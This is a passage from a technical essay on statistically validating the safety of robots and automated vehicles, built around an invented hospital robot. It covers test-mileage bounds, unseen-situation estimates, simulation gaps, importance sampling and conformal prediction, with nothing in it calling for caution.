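| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
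| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

The three risks add up to about 0.20 crashes per hour. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% upper bound on the total is about 0.27. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that these rates would be unacceptable in a real product; they chose a simple controller to make the example easy to reproduce. Estimating the risk of a safer system would take far more data because its crashes would be rarer.

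### Why errors in exposure can dominate

Between 93% and 98% of the variance came from the first term in the formula, which contains the uncertainty in the crash probability, so uncertainty in the number of encounters mattered little. Most of the uncertainty in the crash probability came from the limited recordings. The limited number of simulations contributed a standard deviation less than a tenth as large, so running more would barely have reduced the total.

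The crash probability depends on the recordings because it is an average over mild and severe versions of the same scenario. How often the severe versions occur is also a question of exposure, and it is hard to estimate because nearly all the crashes come from a few extreme combinations of speed and distance. For example, after about 37 hours of driving, the car was travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when it approached a vehicle doing 41, and the estimated risk jumped visibly because of that single encounter.

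De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) found in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* that the choice of statistical model can matter even more than the amount of data. They took 2,916 cases of a vehicle cutting in on German motorways and fitted two models of how speeds and distances vary. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on each recorded case and adds up the bumps. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to reshape a standard bell curve to match the data. They then simulated the same driver model under both.

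Kernel density estimation gave a collision probability about 40 times higher, on average, than the normalizing flow did. The flow fitted unseen cases better overall, but for the most extreme cases, where collisions occur, it was no better, and with little data it was worse. The true collision probability was unknown, so the researchers couldn't tell which estimate was closer. Repeating the kernel calculation on the full data set gave nearly the same answer every time, which shows that a stable answer can still depend heavily on the model. A 40-fold error would raise the robot's hypothetical total from 0.5 injuries per 100,000 missions to 20.

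Exposure also depends on the system itself. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to the TNO method, which took its exposure figures from human drivers. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of an automated car that keeps a longer gap. A louder robot would meet fewer people stepping out of doorways, because they would hear it coming. The hospital should therefore count encounters with the robot it intends to use, running at the intended speed.

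### Making the road test shorter

The sum over known scenarios does not cover unknown ones, and testing for those takes a great deal of driving. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) modelled the argument in ISO 21448 and used the model to assess ten ways to shorten the test. They did not give an overall figure for how much testing they could avoid. The researchers worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, which funded the research.

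One example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason and may cause a rear-end collision. The developer chooses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions as a benchmark and derives a tolerable rate from it. The rule of three then gives the distance the car must drive without braking unnecessarily, at 95% confidence.

The example in ISO 21448 uses only 67% confidence, which would reduce the robot's test from 300,000 missions to about 111,000. Raising the confidence from 67% to 99% multiplies the test distance by about 4.2. Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which corresponds to starting from 63%. They found no published attempt to justify a shorter test by accepting lower confidence, and they consider doing so without a good reason a serious threat to validity.

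Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm can reduce the number of test missions far more, since most hazardous behaviour hurts nobody. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot sometimes takes a blind corner too fast. Someone is coming the other way one time in five, that person fails to step aside one time in four, and the contact causes an injury one time in five. Only 1 in 100 fast corners then leads to an injury, so the hospital could tolerate one fast corner per 1,000 missions. To show that the robot meets this limit, it would need about 3,000 missions without a fast corner instead of 300,000 without an injury. This reduction is only as reliable as the three fractions. If people fail to step aside half the time, the tolerable rate halves. The calculation also assumes that nothing else injures people, so the hospital would have to divide its injury target among all the hazardous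 behaviours it can name.

Developers can also reuse several kinds of evidence. An emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily only after it wrongly predicts a collision, and wrong predictions may be much more common than unnecessary braking. Betschinske and colleagues had earlier proposed running the current software on recordings from older vehicles to measure what fraction of wrong predictions lead to braking. The road test then only has to show that wrong predictions are rare enough. If the developer has 97.5% confidence in each of the two results, the combined confidence is at least 95%. This method works only if the old recordings produce the same pattern of wrong predictions as the new vehicle would, and the researchers list proving this as an open problem.

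Replaying recordings can also save a developer from repeating the whole road test after every software update. The hospital could run camera footage from its 60,000 invented missions through each new version, although a recording can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently. This no longer works when the hardware changes, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position records different images. In 2021 the car supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues could find no details of how it works.

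Researchers can also use near misses to estimate how often collisions would occur. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest calls and extends it to collisions. Earlier studies of ordinary driving used this method to obtain collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a conventional test would need. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

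Statistical methods can also appear to reduce the testing needed without adding any evidence. Some engineers use the Jeffreys prior, a Bayesian prior that favours failure rates near zero. With it, the robot would need about 192,000 failure-free missions instead of 300,000, purely because of the prior's shape. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge. They also examined sequential testing, in which the developer checks results continuously and stops when they are clear enough. This is useful when failures occur, because the developer need not start again after each one. At 99% confidence, however, it is shorter than the shortest failure-free test only if the developer accepts at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system good enough to pass.

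Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the ten approaches was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none could replace road testing entirely. They describe their ratings of the approaches as subjective.

### Estimating how often something new turns up

A test drive also contains information about situations that did not occur in it. If the last few thousand missions kept producing surprises, there are probably many more to come. I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimate while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts:

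probability that the next mission meets a new type of situation ≈ types seen exactly once / number of missions

This works because a mission's type is missing from the rest of the record only if that type occurred exactly once. The fraction of missions whose type occurred exactly once therefore estimates how often a new mission would be of a type not yet recorded. The reasoning requires the missions to be independent and the conditions to stay the same.

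Suppose the hospital assigns each of its 60,000 invented missions to a type and finds that 30 types occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that a mission will meet a new type is then 30/60,000, or 50 per 100,000. The target allows 1 injury per 100,000 missions, so even if the known situations cause no injuries, no more than 2% of the missions that meet a new type can result in injury. If the known situations account for half the allowed injuries, as in the invented table, the limit is 1%.

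With only 30 such types, the estimate depends heavily on chance. The standard deviation of its error is roughly the square root of (types seen once + 2 × types seen twice), divided by the number of missions. If 15 types occurred exactly twice (also an invented figure), the 95% upper bound is about 1 mission in 1,400, and the 2% falls to 1.4%. The error could be far larger in other settings. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 60,000 missions, that gives a typical error six times the robot's estimate, but this worst case involves tens of thousands of types seen once, far more than the hospital's 30.

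A mission can also include several new types of situation. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the Good-Turing method to observations with several features each. Applied to missions, it estimates the average number of new types per mission, which is an upper limit on the share of missions that include any new type.

### What the estimate leaves open

The hospital still has to show that injuries occur in no more than 2% of new situations. Its closest evidence is the 30 types of situation it met only once, none of which led to an injury. By the rule of three, the injury rate in such situations could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying 10% by 1 in 2,000 gives 5 per 100,000 missions, the same bound the hospital had before it sorted its missions, because sorting them added no evidence about injuries.

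The estimate becomes useful when the hospital can separately test how the robot responds to new situations. About 150 staged encounters with unfamiliar objects, all without injury, would support the 2% figure with 95% confidence if they fairly represented the situations the robot has yet to face. They probably wouldn't, because people can only stage situations they think of.

The estimate also depends on how the hospital draws its categories, even though the corridors stay the same. If it distinguishes beds by ward, lighting and number of porters, 600 types might occur exactly once, and the estimate becomes 1 mission in 100. If it sorts everything into "person", "object" and "door", no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) avoids fixed types by counting an observation as new if it lies further than a chosen distance from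 all the others, but someone still has to choose the distance and decide how to measure it. The hospital should at least fix its categories before it looks at the missions, and check how much the estimate changes with finer or coarser ones.

Someone also has to notice that a situation is new. If the robot's own perception network sorts the missions by situation type, it may record a patient under a blanket as a pile of laundry, and the count of new situation types will be too low.

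More testing reduces the rate of surprises, but sometimes very slowly. If the number of types seen once grows with the square root of the number of missions, the hospital has to run four times as many missions to halve the rate. If it grows as the number of missions to the power 0.8, halving the rate takes 32 times as many. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that such a long tail of rare triggering events could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazards. Correcting the robot's behaviour in the 30 situations would reduce the known risk but not the estimate of 1 in 2,000, which covers types the robot has never encountered.

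Good–Turing estimation gives a single total probability for all unseen types of situation, not how severe the harm in them would be. Two hospitals could both expect a new situation once in 2,000 missions, one because visitors keep leaving odd-shaped parcels in the corridors and the other because patients sometimes collapse there.

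## What simulation adds and where its error sets the limit

A simulator could help make up the hospital's shortage of missions. It can run a virtual copy of the robot through virtual corridors thousands of times a night, with as many odd-shaped parcels and collapsing patients as the engineers want, without hurting anyone. A fleet of 50 robots would need about eight months to complete the missing 240,000 missions, while a computer cluster might need a weekend (an invented figure). The value of those virtual missions depends on the simulation gap, the difference between the robot's predicted behavior and its actual behavior.

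### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap between simulation and reality is mechanical. A simulator calculates how the robot's wheels grip the floor from a friction value that somebody measured or guessed, and the value for dry linoleum is wrong when the floor is wet from cleaning. Contact is harder to model, for instance when the bumper pushes a drip stand that tips as well as slides. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list friction and contact among the reasons why simulated robot arms behave differently from real ones, along with differences in lighting and surface texture that change the camera images. The gap also comes from real motors, which respond late and don't respond to very small commands, and from people in a real corridor, who keep walking while the perception network processes an image.

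People are probably the hardest part to simulate, because the laws of physics don't predict what a visitor reading a text message will do. Engineers have to build simulated people from recordings of real ones, and those recordings contain very few of the mistakes that lead to injuries.

### Measuring the gap with paired trials

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same trial in both. They run the robot in the real corridor, then recreate the scene in the simulator as closely as they can and run the same software there. From many such pairs, they calculate the average difference between the real and simulated results, and the correlation ρ (rho) between them. The correlation is 1 if the simulated results rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and about 0 if they don't help predict which real trials will go well.

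A simulator can be right on average and still predict individual trials poorly. In one test by Badithela and colleagues, a robot arm's average score was 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation, but the correlation between real and simulated scores was only 0.59. The arm often did badly on different trials in the two settings.

Part of that mismatch would remain even with an excellent simulator, because a real trial repeated from the same starting position can turn out differently, and some learned control software draws random numbers as it runs. The researchers therefore used the same random seed in the real and simulated trials. For each real starting position, they also averaged 20 simulated runs that began at different points within a 2-centimetre square.

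### Correcting the simulated average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. It takes the simulated average and corrects it by the average difference in the paired trials:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the robot leaves at least half a metre when it passes someone (all figures here are invented). The robot leaves enough room in 92% of 10,000 simulated encounters. The hospital also stages 200 real encounters and simulates the same 200. The robot leaves enough room in 88% of the real ones and 91% of the simulated ones, so the hospital subtracts 3 percentage points from 92% and estimates 89%. The 200 real encounters alone would give 88%, with a margin of about 4.5 points either way at 95% confidence. If the correlation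 between the paired real and simulated results is 0.8, the margin of the corrected estimate is about 2.8 points.

The correlation determines how much the margin shrinks. Simulated results can account for a share ρ² of the variation in real results, and the remaining share, 1 − ρ², is unpredictable from the simulator. Running enough simulations averages out the predictable share, so the real trials only have to average out the rest. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove the formula for this when the developer gives the simulated results the best possible weight. With n pairs, k additional simulated trials and a variance of σ² in the real results:

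variance of the estimate = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

As k grows, the variance approaches (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, the same as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials would give without a simulator. With ρ = 0.8, each pair can replace up to 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, real trials. The hospital's 200 staged encounters could then give as precise an estimate as up to 556 encounters without a simulator.

| Correlation ρ | Real trials each pair is worth, with unlimited simulation | With 10 extra simulated trials per pair |
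|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 5.6 |

A mediocre simulator therefore saves very little real driving, however often the developer runs it. Luo and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA found examples at both extremes of correlation between real and simulated results. At the high end, the correlation was 0.995 for estimates of how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, they matched the precision of 807 real drives. Unlimited simulation could have made each pair worth about 100 real drives, so the number of simulated drives limited the precision here.

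For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by less than 1%. Training a model to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. However, the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

### What simulation saved on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to two learned policies, software that turns camera images into movements. One was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of a single task, putting a tomato on a plate. They tested it on the same task with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The other, π₀, is a general-purpose model that they fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each analysis used 60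 pairs and 90% confidence, and they averaged the results over 100 random selections of pairs.

| Policy | Correlation | Extra simulated trials | Average real score | Average simulated score on the same trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 700 | 0.246 | 0.188 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | 0.825 | 0.820 | over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 2,100 | 0.983 | 0.932 | none |

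For the diffusion policy, simulation narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved about a quarter of the real testing. A correlation of 0.7 suggests that the saving could be about half, with each pair worth about two real trials. One likely reason for the smaller saving is that an interval guaranteed for small samples has to allow for the full range of possible values, which is −1 to 1 for the difference between two scores but only 0 to 1 for a single score. The *Sim2Val* formula has no such guarantee. When Badithela and colleagues tested that method using one simulator in place of reality, its intervals appeared to contain the true average less often as they added simulated trials.

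The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated trials resemble the paired ones. The extra objects came from a separate library of 3D models, and in simulation π₀ scored 0.772 on them, compared with 0.820 on models of the real objects. Every pair used a real object, so the correction could not account for any difference between the two collections. The researchers acknowledge that no large library of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

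π₀ almost always succeeded from the three easier positions. The few poor results in simulation did not match those in reality, and the simulator gave no benefit. The same difficulty arises with a hospital robot that rarely injures anyone.

### Limiting the error in every state

An average difference can hide a large error in one corner of the building. A simulation-gap function instead sets a limit on the error for each state the robot can be in and each command it can receive. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, define one for systems that behave partly at random:

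|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here x is the current state, such as position and heading, and u is the command, such as a speed and a rate of turn. The model is a short set of equations used to design the robot's controller. The simulator is much more detailed and stands in for the real robot.

To find γ (gamma), the researchers sample states densely enough that every possible state lies within a small distance of a sampled one. For each sampled state and command, they run the simulator 1,000 times and compare the average result with the model's prediction. An optimisation program then finds the lowest function, of a form chosen beforehand, that is at least as large as every difference. The researchers add one margin for the states between samples and another for the error from averaging only 1,000 runs.

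These margins require a finite list of commands and a known maximum variance for the random variation. They also require that the average simulator result and the model's prediction change no faster than a known rate as the state changes, a condition called Lipschitz continuity.

In the main experiment, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It collided in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller based on the researchers' earlier method, which ignored randomness, and in none of 1,000 runs with a controller based on the new function. In another experiment, the new method kept a simulated pendulum within its limits on average, which the earlier method had failed to do.

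The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot, but its formula yields only about 57% with the variances and tolerances it lists, so at least one of the printed values is probably wrong. The guarantee also covers only the robot's average path, and individual runs can stray from it. The 1,000 runs without a collision are separate evidence, and by the rule of three they support a collision rate of no more than 3 per 1,000 runs.

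Sangeerth and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the gap against real-world data. Collecting the data for the TurtleBot's three state variables took 8.7 hours, and the number of states to sample grows steeply with each added variable. A camera image has thousands of variables, so nobody could cover the hospital robot's possible inputs this way.

### Making rare events common

Even in a perfect simulator, most missions would be uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then corrects the result by weighting each run. The weight is the run's probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. Suppose a visitor backs out of a doorway without looking in 1 of every 1,000 missions, and the engineers raise this to 1 in 2 (both figures are invented). Each collision with such a visitor then counts as 1/500 of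 a collision.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a stretch of Californian motorway and found that importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. For the rarest events they tested, 100,000 runs with importance sampling gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with a standard error of 14.1 for the same number of ordinary runs.

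More recently, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to estimate the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in city traffic. In a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track, the system had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. The tests also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

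The estimate is unbiased only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. To check this, the researchers compared crash rates for human drivers, which were 2.93 per million miles in the simulator and 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had tuned the simulator towards crash statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice a nearby vehicle, and that they adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. Crashes between human drivers also provide little evidence of how people will behave around an automated car.

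The weights correct for how often something happens in the simulator, but not for errors in what happens next. If the simulated floor is never wet, no choice of weights will produce a skid. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate, but the estimated probability is then less useful. Engineers can confirm a suspected failure on the real robot, but they can't tell from a low simulated failure rate how many real failures the simulator missed.

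### The limit for rare harm

A real injury on a mission is either one that the simulator reproduces or one that it misses. The injuries it reproduces can be no more frequent than simulated injuries overall, so:

real injury rate ≤ simulated injury rate + rate of missed injuries

The hospital can measure the simulated rate as precisely as it likes by running more simulations, but measuring the rate of missed injuries requires pairing real missions with simulated ones, because missed injuries happen in real missions. If n pairs contain no missed injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the missed-injury rate is still about 3/n, by the rule of three.

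Suppose the hospital replays all 60,000 of its real missions in the simulator, and a hundred million further simulated missions give an injury rate of 0.2 per 100,000 (both the mission count and this rate are invented). None of the real missions injured anyone, so there were no injuries for the simulator to miss, and the bound on missed injuries is 5 per 100,000, the same as the bound from the real missions alone. Adding the simulated rate gives a total bound of 5.2 per 100,000, which is slightly worse than the bound without the simulator.

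Without further assumptions, a better formula would not reduce the number of real missions needed. A robot might injure people 5 times per 100,000 missions, always in ways that the simulator cannot reproduce. It would have a 5% chance of completing the 60,000 real missions without an injury. If it did, the data could not distinguish it from a much safer robot, because its simulated record would be just as good. The hospital would therefore still need its 300,000 real missions.

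The hospital has no real injuries from which to calculate how well simulated injuries correlate with real ones, and it would need dozens to estimate the correlation well. It therefore has no basis for assuming a correlation of 0.8, which would multiply its 60,000 missions by 2.8 and make them equivalent to about 167,000. For rare injuries, a correlation of 0.8 could mean that the simulator reproduces 64% of the real ones and invents none. A correlation measured on passing distances or braking times may be very different from the correlation for injuries.

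### Assumptions that could tighten the bound

The hospital could record how close the robot came to each person instead of only whether it injured anyone. Every encounter would then provide a measurement, and simulated distances may correlate closely with real ones. The almost sixfold gain at intersections in *Sim2Val* came from a measure of this kind. However, Luo and colleagues estimated an average distance, and they warn that their method does not cover rare extremes. The hospital could know that the robot passes people at 60 centimetres on average, give or take 1 centimetre (invented figures), and still know very little about how often it makes contact.

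Extreme value analysis could estimate a collision rate from near misses, but only if collisions are more severe versions of the same events. A robot that brakes slightly late will have many close calls before it hits someone. One that fails to detect a patient under a blanket may have none, because it normally keeps a good distance from everyone it can detect.

The choice of measure also affects which events look dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car. This gave smaller values for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, so many of the events that looked most dangerous were sideswipes.

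A proven limit on the simulator's error could make simulated missions direct evidence about collisions, provided that the missions represented the robot's real work. Suppose engineers could show that the simulated distance between the robot and a person never differs from the real distance by more than 10 centimetres. The hospital could then count every simulated approach within 10 centimetres as a collision, and that count would include every collision that would happen in reality. If 300,000 simulated missions passed without such an approach, they would support the target.

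Any doubt about the limit uses up part of the 5% chance of error that a 95% claim allows. If the engineers were 95.95% confident in the limit, the figure published for the TurtleBot, only 0.95% would remain for chance. The hospital would then need about 466,000 simulated missions instead of 300,000, which is little extra work if the limit holds.

The limit is hard to prove because it has to cover the people in the corridor as well as the robot, and it must hold on every mission, not just on average. It also applies only to the conditions the engineers included. If they left out wet floors, a skid can carry the robot well beyond the 10 centimetres.

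The perception network makes such a proof even harder. The proof requires small changes in the situation to have small effects, which is usually true of wheels and motors but not always of a learned component. If the real robot misses a wheelchair that the simulated one detects, the real robot keeps driving while the simulated one stops, and the distance between them soon exceeds 10 centimetres.

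## When a learned system meets conditions it was not tested in

The hospital's bound of 5 injuries per 100,000 missions applies to the robot in the corridors where it completed its 60,000 hypothetical missions, with the mix of people, light and obstacles it met there. Suppose a second hospital wants the same robot. It has an orthopaedic ward, so more of its patients use crutches, and a glass walkway joins its two buildings. The bound does not apply there as it stands, even though the robot is the same. Rueß and Burton point out that the operational domain can also shift over time and produce conditions that nobody considered during design, as might happen if the first hospital replaced its lighting.

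### Carrying a bound to a new place

The injury rate is still a sum over situations, each contributing its share of missions times its probability of injury. If no situation becomes more than w times as common, each term grows by at most a factor of w, and so does the total. With w = 3 (an invented figure), the bound at the second hospital is 15 per 100,000, or 15 times the target. This bound also holds with 95% confidence, because the limit on growth applies whatever the true rate is.

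The bound is tripled in case all the risk lies in the situations that have become more common, which a record without injuries can't rule out. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, reached the same factor for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They divide each type of demand's share of real use by its share of the tests, and multiply the bound by the largest ratio. For the robot, this is equivalent to counting only a third of its 60,000 missions, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3/20,000.

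The upper bound on a system's failure rate rises most when situations that were rare in testing become more common in use. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which are of the rarest type, giving a 95% confidence bound of 1 failure per 1,000 demands. If that type then rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 40 per 1,000. Passing another 300 tests of the rare type would have kept it to 2.2 per 1,000.

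The same remedy works for the robot. Suppose a patient on crutches crossed its path in 600 of the 60,000 missions, or 1%, and the second hospital expects this in 3%. If nothing else becomes more common, another 1,200 missions with a patient on crutches and no injury would bring the bound back to 5 per 100,000.

A different rule applies to situations the robot has never been tested in. If they make up a share s of its use, they can raise the probability of failure by as much as s, because the record doesn't rule out failure every time they occur. Suppose 5% of missions at the second hospital cross the glass walkway (again invented). The worst-case bound is then about 5,005 injuries per 100,000 missions, which is a thousand times the old one and too high to help with any decision. The 60,000 missions provide no evidence that the robot won't injure someone on every crossing, although nobody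 expects it to.

The second hospital could keep the robot out of the walkway or test it there. If the mix of other missions stays the same, 3,000 clean missions through the walkway would restore the bound of 5 per 100,000, because a situation that makes up 5% of use needs only 5% as many tests.

Both rules assume that someone can count the situations and that the probability of injury within each one stays the same. Patients on crutches are easy to count, but the perception network responds to images, and nobody can say how much more common a particular image will be in the new building. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such frequency ratios are hard to evaluate, especially for data with many variables, and this has limited the practical use of methods that depend on them. Dividing situations into finer categories makes a constant probability within each one more plausible,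 but it also makes it more likely that some category is new or has become far more common.

### When the same situation looks different

A driving model may handle a stop signal well in clear images and badly in noisy ones. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA measured such changes in *When and How Severely* (2026). They tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, which is a single network that plans a path from camera images and writes a short explanation of its decision. It has 10 billion parameters. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening and two densities of fog.

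The noise limit for each driving situation was the highest tested level at which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. The tested levels were 10, 30, 50 and 70. For all situations together, the limit was 50.

| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Severe share when the explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
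| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |
| Edging to the right | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit is too strict for some situations and too loose for others. Their intervals support this only weakly, because every one includes both 50 and 70. On the clips that they could assign to a situation, the overall limit was 50 rather than 70 because the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres above the permitted 2.209. Only one situation had a stricter limit than the overall one, and that limit is based on seven clips.

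The altered images changed the model's explanation in 34% of cases, and the planned path then moved about five times as far as it did when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers sorted these larger movements into six bands and called the top two severe. Stop signals had a looser noise limit than lane keeping but four times the share of severe changes. The researchers reason that a traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, but a model that misreads it may drive on instead of stopping, whereas poor lane keeping usually means a small drift.

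The researchers therefore propose that the operational design domain state both a noise limit and a severe share for each situation. "Severe" means a large change in the planned path, because the clips can't show whether a crash would have followed. The study covers one model and one dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that the 15% margin is arbitrary.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a learned component's predictions without assuming anything about how the component works. Suppose the robot predicts where a nearby person will be in one second. The hospital first collects a calibration set of 99 recorded encounters that the developers didn't use for training (all figures in this example are invented). It scores each encounter by the distance between the predicted position and the real one, sorts the scores, and takes the 95th smallest, say 40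 centimetres, as the threshold. From then on, the robot treats everything within 40 centimetres of each predicted position as occupied.

The method guarantees that the circle will contain the person with a probability of at least 95%. If the new encounter is of the same kind as the 99 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. *CompCPZ* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, states the general rule for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α (alpha):

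position of the threshold = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases, because the threshold's rank among those cases can't be higher than the number of cases. A guarantee of at most 1 miss per 100,000 would need 99,999, so for rare events the method needs no less data than ordinary testing.

The 95% is an average over all encounters. If patients on crutches make up a tenth of them, the circle could contain everyone else every time and patients on crutches only half the time, and the average would still be 95%. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital that happened to record 99 easy encounters could get a circle that is too small.

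The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Successive moments of one mission are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) deals with this by calibrating on whole runs, but its guarantee still holds only if conditions don't change. The robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people move differently when the robot changes its plan, so a circle calibrated on the old plan may be too small for the new one.

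If engineers can bound how much conditions will change, they can enlarge the circles to allow for it, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes. The first transfer rule also applies, so if no kind of encounter becomes more than three times as common, a miss rate of 5% can rise to at most 15%.

Adaptive versions of the method widen the threshold after a miss and narrow it after a success during use. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) trained a robot with one of these versions in a simulated crowd of 20 people. They aimed for 90% coverage and used ellipses instead of circles because people's movements are harder to predict in some directions than in others. They then changed how the crowd moved.

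| Crowd | Coverage (target 90%) | Runs with a collision | Collisions with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | not reported | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Two streams merging | 87–88% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| Two streams crossing the robot's path | 79–81% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| People speeding up | not reported | 24.3% | 30.1% |

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier method, which adapts circles in a similar way. The new method had fewer collisions than the earlier one in every crowd, but still had 6 to 11 times as many in the changed crowds as in the familiar crowd. In the merging crowd, collisions rose sixfold even though coverage was only 2 or 3 points below its target. Coverage concerns predictions of where people will be, and a robot can predict this correctly and still have no room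 to avoid them.

Adaptation also takes time. In the crossing crowd, coverage of the next quarter-second was 88% after 2.5 seconds, 74% after 10 seconds and 90% after 20 seconds. Li and colleagues capped the size of the ellipses so that the robot could still find a way through, and they note that the cap removes the formal guarantee. They also demonstrated the trained software on a real robot but reported no collision rates for it.

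### Guarantees for a learned policy

A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound uses results from a policy's training environments to limit how poorly it performs on average in new ones. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the idea to robots and tried it on a small drone flying among obstacles. Developers start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible policies, which they fix before seeing the training data. Training shifts the probability towards policies that perform well, and the robot then draws its policy at random from the resulting distribution.

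If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and 1 and the N training environments are independent draws from the same source, a common form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ (delta):

average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training moved the probabilities from the prior, so a policy that had to learn a lot gets a weaker guarantee.

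The bound is too loose for rare injuries. Suppose the robot had trained in 60,000 environments without injuring anyone, and KL were zero, the best possible case. At 95% confidence, this formula would give an upper bound of about 875 injuries per 100,000 runs. A tighter version of the theorem gives about 15, still three times the bound from the rule of three, and any real training would raise it. However, the theorem doesn't require a separate test set, which can make it worthwhile when failures happen in several per cent of runs.

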